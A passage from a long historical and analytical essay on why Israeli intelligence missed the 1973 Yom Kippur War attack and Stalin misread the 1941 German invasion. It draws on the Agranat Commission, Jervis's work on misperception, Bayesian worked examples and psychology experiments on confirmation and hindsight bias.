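Aman thought Egypt was deliberately creating the atmosphere of an approaching war. Sadat's cabinet had met in the military operations room, Cairo radio was broadcasting slogans, and the government was recruiting volunteers for "popular resistance". Analysts attributed the warnings to this atmosphere and explained the call-up of reservists as training. In a paper for American intelligence on 11 May, they rated the probability of renewed fighting as low, reasoning that Sadat knew how badly it would end for him. They were more cautious about Syria and admitted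 that it was hard to avoid the impression that the Syrians were preparing to fight.

Dayan was less convinced. Bob reports in *Declassified Yom Kippur War papers reveal new insights into '73 intel units* that Ben-Porat later testified that Zeira had repeatedly disagreed with Dayan's view that Egypt was preparing to attack. Israel went on an alert code-named Blue-White. No attack came, and by mid-May Egypt was releasing its reservists.

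Aman became more confident as a result. Yona Bendman, who headed the Egyptian branch, told the Agranat Commission that the spring was one reason his analysts did not take the autumn build-up seriously. Zeira similarly told the commission that, after the Egyptian build-ups of 1971, 1972 and May 1973, an officer who looks at such a thing "for the fourth time" takes it as evidence of a drill. His testimony appears in Ginsburg's article *New Yom Kippur War testimony details the failures*.

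It is still unclear whether Aman was right in the spring of 1973 to think an Egyptian attack unlikely, and Bar-Joseph leaves the question open. Sadat wrote in his memoirs that he had never meant to fight in May and had created the tension to mislead Israel. But in 1974 he told an Egyptian newspaper that he had meant to fight then and changed his mind, partly because of an upcoming US-Soviet summit. Syria's president, Hafez al-Assad, claimed that he had persuaded Sadat to wait until the autumn at a meeting near Alexandria on 23 and 24 April. Gamasy denied that anyone had decided on a May war.

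Aman could have considered a postponement at the time, because its sources were reporting one. Early in May a well-placed source said that Egypt had put the attack off by a few weeks, and on 22 May he reported a further delay of a month. Another good source had said much the same on 20 May. A quiet May was to be expected whether Egypt had never meant to fight or had decided to fight later, so it should have added little to anyone's confidence in the conception. As far as Bar-Joseph can tell, Aman never examined the possibility of a postponement.

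### June to September

On 12 June Marwan reported that Sadat had told Assad he intended to go to war at the end of September or the beginning of October. This was accurate, though the two presidents did not settle on 6 October until the last days of August. But Marwan weakened the effect of his reports by adding his opinions, which he kept separate from the facts. Until the eve of the war, he thought Sadat might not be serious. Bar-Joseph does not think this excused Aman for disregarding the facts.

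Aman also had reason to think that Egypt was getting some of the weapons it was supposedly waiting for. The Jerusalem Post reports that Zeira was convinced Egypt would not fight until it had received long-range bombers and Scud missiles from the Soviet Union. On 26 August the Egyptian branch wrote that a brigade of Scud launchers was now much more likely to have arrived. The analysts did not discuss what this meant for the chances of war. They might have argued that the bombers were still missing and that the missiles would take time to become operational.

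Syria began strengthening its air defences opposite the Golan in August and its ground forces there in early September. On 13 September Israeli pilots shot down 13 Syrian aircraft in one air battle and lost one of their own. After that defeat, Aman could reasonably explain everything Syria did next as fear of another blow or a desire for revenge.

King Hussein of Jordan sent Meir a message on 23 September asking to see her urgently, according to the research institute MEI, and they met two days later. He told her that the Syrian army was in position to attack and was coordinating with the Egyptians. Meir asked whether Syria would go to war alone, and he said it would not.

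That answer agreed with the second half of the conception. Aman reasoned that Egypt was not going to fight, so Syria would not either, and Syria's deployment had to be defensive. But the answer also implied that if Syria really was preparing to attack, Egypt had to be preparing too. Zeira and the head of the Research Department, Arieh Shalev, made light of the king's message in small meetings of senior officers, and the department's digests did not mention it. Meir then travelled to Europe and, according to Ynetnews, held no discussion of the situation until she returned on 3 October.

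On 26 September one of the sources from the spring reported that Egypt would soon open fire and cross the canal, and he repeated the warning four days later. As far as Bar-Joseph knows, Aman did not include the first report in any of its documents. On 29 September American intelligence passed on an updated Syrian war plan and reported that Syria would complete its preparations by the end of the month. Aman replied on 2 October that this was a general plan for which the Syrians had trained during the year, and that they were unlikely to carry it out soon.

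On 30 September a source whom the Mossad considered reliable said that Egypt and Syria would attack the next day. The head of Aman's Syrian branch passed the warning to Northern Command that night without permission, and the command went on alert. No attack came, and Shalev reprimanded the branch head. When the source's handlers questioned him again, he gave a less clear account, in which the operation would start as an exercise and become an attack if Israel provided a pretext. He had the date wrong, but he was right that Egypt would use an exercise as cover.

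### The exercise

Aman knew that Egypt had scheduled the exercise, Tahrir 41, for 1 to 7 October and that its subject was the conquest of Sinai. From 30 September, Aman used the exercise to explain almost everything that happened near the canal. Bar-Joseph's study gives the following signs and Aman's explanations for them.

| Date of Aman's explanation | What Aman knew | How Aman explained it |
|---|---|---|
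| 24 September | Air photographs showed the Syrian army in full emergency deployment | Very probably fear of an Israeli strike, though it would also make an attack easier |
| 29 September | Egypt was raising its alert and moving troops to the canal | Fear of an Israeli air attack, increased by the anniversary of Nasser's death and perhaps by Ramadan |
| 30 September | Convoys were moving up, possibly with crossing equipment, and Egypt was calling up reservists and civilian fishing boats | The exercise alone |
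| 2 October | 1,500 tonnes of live ammunition had gone to troops in the Red Sea area | Possibly practice for the supply system |
| 2 October | Egyptian engineers were improving the slopes for launching boats and bridges into the canal | Part of the exercise |
| 2 October | Egyptian officers had permission to go on pilgrimage to Mecca in mid-October | A sign of normal routine |
| 2 October | Syria had moved a bridging battalion, an armoured brigade and Sukhoi bombers forward | Mainly defensive |

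Several of these explanations were plausible on their own, since armies move ammunition and reservists for exercises. (The pilgrimage was part of an Egyptian deception plan.) But Aman had decided in advance that some of these signs would mean war. Syria's transfer of aircraft to forward airfields, for example, was in the most serious category on Aman's list of indicators. The armoured brigade normally protected the Syrian government around Homs and Hama, and Israel knew that the Syrian war plan called for it to join one of the attacking divisions.

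Aman's publications left out other reports that did not fit the exercise well. Egyptian officers in various units had orders to collect sealed, top-secret instructions. Some of the orders Israel learned of did not name the exercise. Radio traffic was also much lighter than in earlier exercises of the kind, and Aman did not try to explain the difference in writing.

On 3 October Shalev briefed Meir, Dayan and Elazar. He told them, accurately, that the Egyptian and Syrian forces were certainly able to attack from their present positions. But based on a great deal of recent material, he believed Egypt still thought itself unable to go to war, and he did not think a joint attack was likely. He added that Egypt would release its reservists on the 10th.

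### The photographs and the Soviet departure

On 4 October an Israeli aircraft photographed the canal zone. The pictures showed the Egyptian army in a full emergency deployment, larger than any Aman had seen before. Photographs of the Golan taken the next day showed almost all of Syria's medium artillery in forward positions, a few kilometres from the Israeli line and within range of the whole Heights.

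Aman could not easily attribute all of this to an exercise, so it changed its explanation. In a digest issued at 10 a.m. on 5 October, its analysts wrote that the Egyptians were afraid Israel would take advantage of the exercise and the Ramadan holiday to attack them. The analysts thought Israel's photographic flights had probably increased this fear. Bar-Joseph points out that Aman had no information that the Egyptians or the Syrians were afraid. It had inferred the fear from the deployments it was trying to explain.

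The same digest listed nearly every sign that Aman had chosen in advance as an indicator of war. In its closing paragraphs, the analysts acknowledged that the deployment on the canal apparently contained signs of an attack. But they wrote that, to the best of their judgement, the Egyptians had not changed their view of the balance of forces, so the probability that they meant to fight was "low". That assumption came from the conception, and the analysts had not revised it in light of the evidence they had listed.

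The departure of the Soviets troubled Aman more. Sadat and Assad had told the Soviet ambassadors on 3 and 4 October that war was coming, and the Soviet leadership decided to fly out its citizens, knowing this might give the plan away. From the evening of the 4th, Israel detected Soviet families and some advisers hurriedly leaving Syria and then Egypt. Most of the Soviet naval ships in Egyptian ports also left.

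At 2:40 a.m. on 5 October, Aman gave its first explanation for the Soviet departure from Syria. It thought Syria had most likely expelled the Soviets, as Egypt had in 1972. It added that Moscow might instead be expecting a war, and that this explanation would become more likely if the Soviets were also leaving Egypt. When Aman learned that they were, it concluded that Moscow feared an Egyptian and Syrian attack, but it still rated such an attack as unlikely. It did not explain why the Soviets, who had advisers in both armies, would be wrong.

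That morning Zeira told Dayan that without the Soviet departure he would have read the signs as anxiety about Israel, but that the departure was entirely new. He suggested that the Soviets might know of an Arab attack, fear an Israeli one, or have quarrelled with their hosts. He said his basic estimate had not changed, but he now had some doubt and supported the higher alert that Elazar wanted.

At a General Staff meeting around midday, he said that a coordinated Syrian and Egyptian attack had a "low" probability, "and even lower than low," which became his best-known phrase. If he was wrong, he said, Syria might try to grab some land on the Golan, and Egypt might open fire or send a raid across the canal by helicopter. He considered a large crossing, meant to take both banks and push on towards the mountain passes in Sinai, the least likely of all, but the Egyptian army began a large crossing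 about 26 hours later.

Zeira also said there were more question marks than a day earlier, according to the minutes quoted by Ynetnews. Elazar accepted his assessment. The Times of Israel's *Mossad head warned* reports that generals at the same meeting remarked that the two armies could attack at very short notice. If they disagreed, it was again over intentions, and nobody in the room had better information on those than Zeira.

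Better information reached Aman at 5:15 that afternoon. Its signals unit had intercepted a message from an Arab diplomat with good contacts in Moscow, who reported from Soviet sources that the families were leaving because Egypt and Syria intended to go to war. This was second-hand, but it answered the question Zeira had been asking all day. In a digest timed at 6:35 the next morning, Aman still thought it possible, though now less likely, that the Arabs had sent the Soviets away after a quarrel.

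### Marwan's last warning and the four-hour error

Marwan sent a warning of war on 4 October and met Zamir in London on the night of the 5th. Zamir telephoned Zeira at 2:55 a.m. on 6 October, and Meir's military secretary woke her with the news at 3:50. At about 4:30 Zeira warned that Egypt and Syria would attack at 18:00 that day. According to the Agranat Commission, the army had based its defence plans on Zeira's assurance that it would have enough warning to call up the reserves in an orderly way. The attack came earlier than 18:00, leaving the army less than ten hours to prepare.

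Zamir's full report, translated in the Israel State Archives' *The fateful telegram to Yisrael Lior*, shows why the conception no longer applied. It described the limited war that Sadat had chosen a year earlier, with an advance of only about ten kilometres in the first stage. Sadat was going ahead even though Egypt's new medium-range missiles were not ready. Marwan put the chance of an attack that day at 99 per cent, since Sadat could still change his mind at the last moment.

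When Zamir asked Marwan about the logic of starting a war then, Marwan replied that there was none. He also said that the Egyptians were surprised that Israel had not responded to their preparations. They supposed that the Israelis either were confidently waiting to destroy them or had not understood what was going on.

Bar-Joseph thinks that without this one report Aman would probably have given no warning at all, despite the previous weeks of evidence. Aman's conduct on the last morning supports him. At 7:30 Zeira told Elazar that Egypt and Syria had no apparent political reason to go to war, but that the signs in the field showed they meant to, and that the army must take the threat completely seriously. At 12:30 the Research Department finally wrote that Egypt and Syria seemed to be acting together, as Hussein had told Meir eleven days earlier. But it still weighed the reports of war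 against its assumption that the leaders in Cairo and Damascus knew they could not win.

The hour was wrong simply because it was changed while Marwan was out of touch with his sources. The Egyptians had wanted to attack late in the day and the Syrians at dawn. On 3 October Ismail flew to Damascus, where he and Assad compromised on shortly after 14:00. Marwan went to Libya the same day to arrange for Egyptian ships and airliners to shelter there. He told Zamir that the attack would come "towards evening", which had been the plan when he last heard, and Zeira's notice gave the time as 18:00.

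The error took four hours from an already hurried mobilisation. The Agranat Commission found that it also disrupted the deployment of the regular troops, particularly along the canal. The cabinet met at noon, and Dayan told the ministers to expect war at 18:00. Meir said the hour was uncertain and might be 16:00, according to the Israel State Archives' *War with Egypt and Syria breaks out*. She was still speaking when the sirens sounded.

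## The view that the theory itself blinded its holders

According to one explanation, the defenders in both wars had enough evidence but misread it because they were too sure of a theory. Its proponents argue that even able analysts working in good faith can make this mistake, because a theory changes what each new report seems to mean.

### The Agranat Commission's case

In Israel this became the official explanation. The Agranat Commission had five members: two Supreme Court judges, the state comptroller and two former chiefs of staff. According to the Israel State Archives' *Golda Meir’s Government and the Agranat Report, April 1974*, they held 140 sessions over the winter, heard 58 witnesses and published a partial report on 1 April 1974.

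The Agranat Commission gave three reasons for Aman's failure. One was Aman's "obdurate adherence" to the conception, which by then was out of date. Another was Zeira's promise of timely warning, which the commission found he had no grounds to give. The last was that the Research Department misjudged the many warnings of the final days before the war, both because of the conception and because its analysts were ready to explain an unprecedented deployment as defence in Syria and an exercise in Egypt.

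Two of these reasons concern the theory. Zeira's promise is a separate mistake, since it would have been dangerous even if Aman had kept an open mind about Egypt. The commission also thought the conception affected what Aman tried to find out. An agency that thinks war is very unlikely has little reason to take risks to check. Zeira had further means of collecting information but did not use them, which the commission attributed to his confidence in the estimate.

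The commission did not describe incompetent men. It called Zeira an officer of "outstanding intellectual ability" who had testified very frankly. He had held the post for only about a year and had inherited a way of thinking that the Research Department had settled before he came. The commission's complaint was that he adopted the conception, reinforced it and was too willing to act as the final judge. (Psychologists have since linked this to a need for cognitive closure, which is an argument about his personality more than about the theory.)

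Shalev, who had run the department's research since 1967, testified that he was flexible about the conception and prepared to reconsider it from time to time. The commission found that his assessments had never departed from it. He had a reputation to defend, but he may also have been sincere, since he could have reviewed the theory regularly and reached the same answer each time if the theory guided his reviews.

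The historian Avi Shlaim (1976), in *Failures in National Intelligence Estimates*, found this analysis convincing but asked where such a widely shared conception had come from. He borrowed the strategist Klaus Knorr's distinction between a "technical surprise", in which the enemy hides something that the victim's expectations allowed for, and a "behavioural surprise", in which the enemy does something those expectations ruled out. A behavioural surprise can happen because the enemy acts irrationally, because the expectations were never realistic, or because they were once realistic but the enemy has changed.

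Shlaim thought that Israel's expectations in 1973 had gone out of date. This fits the narrow conception, about bombers and airfields, and makes the analysts' confidence easier to understand. It fits Israel's official theory of "secure borders" less well, because that theory, like the broad version of the conception, was wrong from the start. The theory held that an attack across the 1967 lines was bound to fail and that the Arabs would therefore not try one.

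American analysts made similar assumptions. An article that the CIA (2012) released describes a conventional wisdom that the Arabs would avoid war at all costs after their defeat in 1967, and that they were ill-suited to modern warfare and could not fool analysts well enough to achieve surprise. The belief that they could not fool analysts was especially harmful, because anyone who held it would take reassuring evidence at face value. The American error suggests that the problem was not limited to a few men in Tel Aviv, although the Americans relied heavily on Aman's assessments and so had not reached the same conclusion independently.

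### Why people see what they expect

The American political scientist Robert Jervis made the general argument before the 1973 war. His *Hypotheses on Misperception* (1968) proposed that decision-makers tend to fit new information into the theories they already hold. He expected this tendency to be stronger when the information is ambiguous and when they are more confident in the theory. He cited an experiment in which the psychologists Jerome Bruner and Leo Postman briefly showed playing cards to people. Some cards had their colours reversed, such as a red spade. People took longer to recognise these cards and at first often mistook them for normal ones. Once they had correctly identified one, they recognised others much faster.

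Jervis was sceptical of explanations based on wishful thinking. He thought that when people's expectations and desires conflict, their expectations usually have the stronger influence. Neither 1941 nor 1973 is a good test of this, because Stalin and the Israelis both expected no war that season and wanted none.

He also thought that fitting facts to a theory is often reasonable. No theory accounts for every observation, and someone who revised a good theory whenever an observation didn't fit would never learn anything. In 1795 the astronomer Lalande noticed that a star had apparently moved. He knew that stars don't shift like that, so he crossed out one observation and put a question mark beside the other. The object was Neptune, and he could have discovered it. But most such discrepancies are mistakes, and an astronomer who chased all of them would get little done.

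Of Jervis's examples, Winston Churchill is the hardest to reconcile with the view that closed minds cause intelligence failures. Churchill was right about Hitler in the 1930s, and Neville Chamberlain, the prime minister who tried to appease Hitler, was wrong. Yet Jervis saw no basic difference in how they handled evidence, since each fitted ambiguous German actions into what he already believed. This supports the claim that honest, able people fail in this way. But if the same habit served Churchill well, it cannot be the whole reason Aman was wrong. A full explanation must also account for why Aman had a bad theory, or why it kept a good one too long.

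Shlaim strengthened the case with other failures. In 1950 the North Korean invasion surprised the US government, which had assumed in its estimates that the Soviet Union would not risk a general war for several years. In 1962 American intelligence was slow to see that Soviet missiles were going to Cuba, and a Senate report blamed the conviction that such a move would be incompatible with Soviet policy. These cases show that the pattern recurs, but not how often a firm theory leads to failure, because the list leaves out the firm theories that turned out to be right. In *Why Intelligence Fails*, Jervis (2010) criticizes the study of failures alone for this reason and applies the criticism to his own cases.

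Jervis still thought that people err more often by holding on to a theory than by giving it up too easily. One reason he gave was that people absorb contrary information more easily when it arrives bit by bit, because each piece conflicts with the theory only slightly and they can dismiss it or make a small exception. The conflict is harder to miss when the information arrives all at once.

This fits Aman's record quite well. In 1967 Egypt deployed its forces within days, and Yariv dropped his belief that it would not fight. In 1973 the contrary evidence arrived over about a year, and the analysts dealt separately with the Giza reports in January, the warnings of the spring and the convoys of late September. The digest of 5 October fits less well. It put nearly all the indicators in one document and still rated war as unlikely. Perhaps it was too late by then, because the analysts had already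 explained most of the indicators.

### A worked example

The argument can be put in terms of probability. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, has a simple form when one uses odds:

odds of war after a report = odds of war before it × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the report is if war is coming than if it is not. *The numbers that follow are invented to illustrate the arithmetic. They are not estimates of what anyone believed in 1973.*

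Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 5% chance of war, or odds of 1 to 19. Bridging equipment then appears at the canal. The analyst would expect to see this 90% of the time if Egypt were about to attack, but only 5% of the time in an ordinary week. The likelihood ratio is 90 divided by 5, or 18, so the odds become 18 to 19 and the probability of war rises to about 49%.

Now suppose the analyst knows that Egypt is holding a canal-crossing exercise. Bridging equipment would then be there 60% of the time even without a war. The ratio falls to 90 divided by 60, or 1.5, and the probability of war rises only from 5% to about 7%. The analyst started with the same 5% and saw the same equipment, so knowing about the exercise accounts for the whole difference.

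Several signs together should be much more persuasive than one, provided they are independent. Four independent signs, each four times as likely if war is coming, are together 256 times as likely (4 × 4 × 4 × 4). But suppose an exercise is under way in a quarter of peaceful weeks and always produces all four signs. The signs then appear together in at least a quarter of peaceful weeks. Even if they always appear before an attack, they are at most four times as likely when war is coming, so the four together are no stronger evidence than one alone.

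| Starting probability of war | Evidence | Combined ratio | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | One sign, no innocent explanation | 18 | 49% |
| 1% | One sign, no innocent explanation | 18 | 15% |
| 5% | One sign, explained by an exercise | 1.5 | 7% |
| 20% | One sign, explained by an exercise | 1.5 | 27% |
| 5% | Four independent signs | 256 | 93% |
| 5% | Four signs, one explanation for all | 4 | 17% |
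| 5% | Signs that need three unrelated explanations | 64 | 77% |

A theory can therefore mislead people both by lowering the probability they start from and by supplying innocent explanations that weaken each piece of evidence. Correcting the first problem does not correct the second. An analyst who starts from 20% but accepts the exercise as an explanation still ends up at only 27%.

The last row of the table bears on what Aman did. Treating four signs as one is reasonable if a single exercise explains them all, but an exercise in Egypt could not explain Syrian artillery near the Golan or Soviet families leaving Damascus. At various points Aman attributed these to Syrian fear of Israel and to a quarrel with Moscow. Each explanation was possible, but if the exercise, the fear and the quarrel were unrelated, and each had a one-in-four chance of being true in peacetime, the chance that all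 three were true was one in 64.

On 5 October, Aman attributed the deployments to fear of an Israeli attack. This explanation was simpler, since it covered both fronts and might also have accounted for the Soviet departure, but Aman had only inferred the fear from the deployments themselves.

A theory that an attack is unlikely also becomes more credible whenever an expected attack does not come. Suppose a tense month had a 98% chance of passing quietly under Aman's theory, and a 70% chance under a rival theory that Egypt would attack as soon as it could. A quiet month is then 1.4 times as likely under Aman's theory. Someone who began by thinking the two theories equally likely would be right to put Aman's at 58% after one quiet month and 73% after three.

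But the likelihood ratio depends on what the rival theory predicts. If the rival theory includes a postponement, such as the one Israel's sources reported in May 1973, it also predicts a quiet month, and the ratio is close to 1. Jervis had warned in 1968 that events often give a theory less independent support than its believers think.

Stalin's theory worked a little differently, in that he expected a bluff to look like an attack. Each new German division was therefore about as likely under a bluff as under an attack (a likelihood ratio close to 1), and a hundred divisions proved little more than one. Only a different kind of evidence, such as the German saboteurs' orders, could have helped him tell the two apart.

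### Experiments on contrary evidence

Psychologists have tested parts of this argument. In 1979 Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper recruited 48 Stanford students, half of them for the death penalty and half against. Each student read two invented studies, one finding that the penalty deterred murder and the other that it did not. On a scale from −8 to 8, supporters rated the first study 3.2 points more convincing than the second, and opponents rated the second 2.2 points more convincing than the first. Both groups also said their views had become more extreme.

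*A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments* (Edwards and Smith, 1996) reports two experiments on how this happens. People spent longer on arguments that contradicted their beliefs, tried harder to refute them and then judged them weaker. People who examine unwelcome arguments more strictly than welcome ones, rather than ignoring them, probably feel that they are being careful.

The finding that people rate contrary evidence as weaker has held up better than the finding that it hardens their views. *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash* (Guess and Coppock, 2020) reports three large survey experiments, one of which repeated the death-penalty study with 118 people. Supporters and opponents again disagreed about which study was better, but when the researchers randomly assigned the evidence people saw, both sides moved in the direction of that evidence. A later list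 of *Errata* corrects eight details without changing this conclusion. People can apparently think poorly of evidence and still be influenced by it a little, as Zeira was by the Soviet departure.

Tolcott, Marvin and Lehner (1989), in *Expert decision-making in evolving situations*, tested army intelligence analysts on a realistic battlefield problem, which is closer to judging a real enemy army than students judging the death penalty. Working in pairs, the analysts chose the most likely of three routes for an enemy attack, stated their confidence, and then received three rounds of 15 reports. According to Cheikes, Brown and colleagues (2004), in *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses*, each round contained three reports in favour of each of the two leading routes and nine neutral ones.

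The new evidence was therefore roughly balanced and on the whole should not have made anyone more confident. Yet the analysts' confidence tended to rise whichever route they had picked. They usually recognised contrary reports as contrary but gave them less weight. They often called such reports neutral, and sometimes deliberate deception.

Cheikes and colleagues then looked for the same effect in a different problem. They gave 24 employees of a research corporation 60 items of evidence about three possible causes of a fatal explosion aboard the battleship USS *Iowa* in 1989. Half had worked as intelligence analysts. After each round of 15 items, the participants divided 100 points among the three causes. They also rated how strongly each item supported or contradicted each cause, some as they read and the others at the end.

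The more confident people were in a cause, the more strongly they rated the next round of evidence in its favour. The correlation was 0.31 overall, 0.47 among people without experience as analysts and 0.23 among those with it. A correlation of zero would mean that prior belief made no difference. The bias lay almost entirely in how much weight people gave the evidence, because they rarely got its direction wrong. They disagreed with the researchers about whether an item supported or contradicted a cause in only 14 of 984 ratings.

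The result agrees with the earlier one, but 24 people is a small sample, and nobody has established what caused the explosion. The researchers had to use their own ratings as the standard.

Heerma van Voss, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing training reduces confirmation bias in national risk analysts*, tested 71 national risk analysts working for one European government, more than half of the country's total. They compared the 56 who gave valid answers with 118 master's students. The questions measured whether people look for evidence that could confirm a hypothesis or for evidence that could refute it. The analysts showed less bias than the students, both on national risks and on unrelated subjects. Even after a 40-minute training session improved their scores, the analysts still gave the biased answer to more than a third of the questions on average.

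Both groups also thought they were less biased than the average person, but this belief was unrelated to how biased they were. Shalev's testimony that he was flexible about the conception, even if honest, is therefore not much evidence of his flexibility.

One experiment, with 62 Dutch military analysts and officer cadets, did not find the bias in most participants. About two-thirds weighed the evidence on both sides of each hypothesis, and only about a fifth relied on supporting evidence alone. But the participants received each item already labelled as consistent or inconsistent with the hypotheses, so they did not have to decide what a report meant, which is the step where a theory would mislead them most.

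Together, the experiments support a moderate version of the explanation. Experts notice contrary evidence but give it too little weight, much as Aman's analysts did in their digest of 5 October. None of the experiments lasted a year or put anyone's career at stake, so they cannot show how large the effect was in Aman.

### When discounting a report becomes an error

A wrong estimate does not prove that the reasoning behind it was bad, though Jervis complains in his 2010 book that critics of intelligence often assume it does. He studied the CIA's failure to foresee the fall of the Shah of Iran in 1979 and its mistaken belief in 2003 that Iraq had active weapons programmes. He found real errors in both cases, but concluded that better analysis would have made the estimates less certain without fundamentally changing them. Shlaim similarly thought that the members of the Agranat Commission dwelt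 on the signals that later proved true and paid too little attention to the conflicting ones.

Analysts can reasonably discount a warning because of the report itself or its source. Most reports that a war is about to start are false, and a source deserves less trust if he has given a wrong date before or only repeats what others have told him.

An analyst who thinks war is unlikely has already allowed for that in his starting probability. If he also dismisses reports as worthless because war is unlikely, and then takes the lack of good reports as confirmation that war is unlikely, he has counted the same belief twice. Aman came close to this on 5 October, when it relied on its old assumption about how Egypt saw the balance of forces, although the troops on the canal were themselves evidence about Egypt's view.

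The line is not perfectly sharp, because it is reasonable to doubt a source more when he reports something very improbable. But that doubt should then extend to his other reports, which in Marwan's case included those that supported the conception.

To make the line clearer, Jervis and Shlaim both recommend writing down in advance what evidence would count against the theory. Aman had done this, at least for military preparations, and by 5 October nearly everything on its list had happened. Yet Aman kept both the list and its estimate unchanged. That is much harder to defend than rejecting the list as a bad one, and it is the best evidence that Aman's error went beyond reasonable caution.

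The same test applies to events that fail to happen. Jervis found that intelligence analysts often overlook the significance of missing evidence. Stalin expected German demands before any attack, and by mid-June 1941 none had come. Suppose, again only for illustration, that a bluffing Hitler had a 60% chance of making his demands by then, while a Hitler planning a surprise attack would make none. Silence was then two and a half times as likely if he was planning an attack as if he was bluffing. Someone who had thought the two equally likely should have raised the probability of an attack to about 71% from this alone. The TASS statement of 13 June presented the absence of demands as a reason for calm.

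## The view that the evidence was ambiguous and the enemy deceptive

Defenders of Stalin and Aman argue that warnings such as the German saboteurs' orders and the Egyptian bridging equipment look clear today because we know the attacks followed. At the time, true reports arrived mixed with false ones, some of which the attackers had planted, and a careful reader with no fixed theory might have misjudged them too.

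### Signals, noise and hindsight

The American historian Roberta Wohlstetter made the classic version of this argument in *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962), where she asked why the United States had not foreseen the Japanese attack of December 1941. She concluded that American analysts had plenty of signals but could not tell them from the noise until after the event, when "a signal is always crystal clear."

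The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff quotes that line in *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, a 1975 paper that a medical journal reprinted in 2003. The paper reports three experiments with students at Israeli universities. In the first, students read about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as the British campaign against the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814, and estimated the probability of four possible outcomes. One group read only the passage. Four other groups each read an added sentence that gave one of the outcomes as the real one, and for three of these groups the sentence was false.

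| Outcome of the Gurkha campaign | Probability, students told nothing | Probability, students told this had happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory (true) | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Fischhoff made 24 comparisons of this kind. The reported outcome looked likelier in every one, by 10.8 percentage points on average.

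The students' beliefs about the outcome also affected which facts they considered relevant. The passage mentioned that British officers had learned caution only after sharp reverses. On a seven-point scale of relevance, one group of students who knew no outcome rated this fact 4.28, compared with 5.78 among those who thought the British had won and 4.11 among those who thought the Gurkhas had won. Historians do something similar when they sort old intelligence reports into signals and noise.

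In the second experiment, 80 students who had read an outcome tried to answer as if they had not. They still rated it 9.2 points more likely than students who did not know it. In the third, 94 students guessed how others who did not know the outcome had answered, and the gap was 8.7 points among those who had been told the outcome. A commission of inquiry has much the same task as the students in the third experiment, since it must judge what people without its knowledge could have seen.

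Later research mostly supports the effect. *Hindsight Bias* (2012), a review, counts more than 800 papers that discuss it. *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in FORRT's online record of replications, lists three attempts to repeat Fischhoff's work, two of which failed. *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias* (Chen and colleagues, 2021) reports the successful one, which repeated Fischhoff's second experiment with 890 people and found an effect of 0.6 standard deviations, fairly large for psychology.

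But by Fischhoff's calculation, hindsight bias only roughly doubled the odds people gave an outcome, on average, and never multiplied them by more than 3.5. Suppose a historian reads the 1973 files and judges that war was 80% likely, or odds of 4 to 1. Halving the odds gives a probability of 67%, and dividing them by 3.5 gives 53%. This is only a rough guide, because Fischhoff's subjects read a 150-word passage and not a year of intelligence reports. Still, a correction of that size would not make "low" a good estimate of the probability of war. A defence of Aman or Stalin must also show that the evidence was misleading at the time.

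### The German story of an ultimatum

There is a good case that German deception misled Stalin in 1941. Barton Whaley, who compiled the list of 84 warnings, thought Stalin's case did not fit Wohlstetter's explanation that warnings get lost in noise. In *Codeword Barbarossa* he argued that the Germans had offered Stalin one clear and false story, in which Hitler would present demands before he did anything else. A convincing false story makes people confident, so they are less likely to take precautions than people whom noise has left uncertain.

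Germany could not hide three million men, so it supplied an innocent explanation for their presence. Weapons and Warfare describes some of the methods. Hermann Göring, the head of the German air force, told British contacts known to be indiscreet that he had drawn up a list of German demands himself. The propaganda ministry spread a rumour that Hitler would ask for a 99-year lease on Ukraine. When the Soviet ambassador visited the Foreign Ministry in Berlin on 18 June, Weizsäcker had a map of the Near East laid out, as if Germany were thinking about the British there.

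The story was believable because Hitler had bullied other countries with demands before. Stalin had done the same to Finland in 1939, negotiating before he invaded.

According to Kotkin, even Stalin's best sources reported both that war was coming and that there would be blackmail. The two reports were compatible, since Hitler could make demands and then attack if Stalin refused them. But anyone who expected demands also expected time to answer them, so the blackmail story misled Stalin mainly about when an attack would come.

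Hitler may also have lied to Stalin directly. In *What Stalin Knew*, Murphy reprints two secret letters from Hitler that he found in published Russian sources. In them, Hitler says he moved troops east to protect them from British bombing and to conceal his preparations for invading Britain. He gives his word "on my honor as a head of state" that Germany will not attack. Steury expects some people to question whether the letters are genuine, but finds them hard to dismiss out of hand.

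If they are genuine, they complicate Whaley's argument, because they give a reason for the build-up that doesn't involve an ultimatum. The Germans would then have given Stalin two very different false stories, both implying that he was safe for the moment.

Kotkin agrees with Stalin that disinformation had contaminated his intelligence, but objects that Stalin "labeled as 'disinformation' whatever he chose not to believe." German deception can explain why Stalin received conflicting reports. It explains less well why he was so suspicious of the reports of war and so trusting of the reports of blackmail, when the same services had supplied both.

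### Fourteen dates that passed

Stalin could also judge the warnings by a long record of failed predictions. Kotkin counts at least 14 specific invasion dates that had passed by 21 June. The earliest report, from 29 December 1940, named March. Others named 6 April, 20 April, 18 May, 20 May, 25 May and 15 June. Only two predictions were left, one for 21 or 22 June and one for 22 to 25 June.

The fuller list in Weapons and Warfare is less damning than the total. It includes "not today or tomorrow", which is too vague to count as a date, and "summer 1941 before the harvest gathering", which was correct.

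Laplace's rule of succession gives a simple estimate of how far such a record should lower trust in the next date. Under the rule, the chance of success next time is (successes + 1) ÷ (trials + 2). After 14 failures in 14 trials, that is 1 in 16, or about 6%. Someone in Stalin's position could reasonably have thought that the next date was probably wrong too.

The rule assumes that each prediction is a fresh trial of the same kind, however, and these were not. Hitler's order of December 1940 told the armed forces to finish their preparations by 15 May, and he postponed the attack in the spring, when he decided to invade Yugoslavia. A source who reported the middle of May may have been describing the real plan. (Germany did attack on 6 April, but it attacked Yugoslavia and Greece.)

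Hitler also had a limited number of possible attack dates in 1941, because he needed time to win before winter. Each week without an attack made one that year less likely overall, but if he was still going to attack that year, it also made an attack in the next few days more likely. Stalin seems to have taken comfort from the first inference and neglected the second.

### What the British concluded

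One test of whether Stalin's mistake was reasonable is how others interpreted similar evidence. The British are a useful comparison because they had no pact with Germany to protect, and their analysts did not risk being shot for disagreeing with the prime minister.

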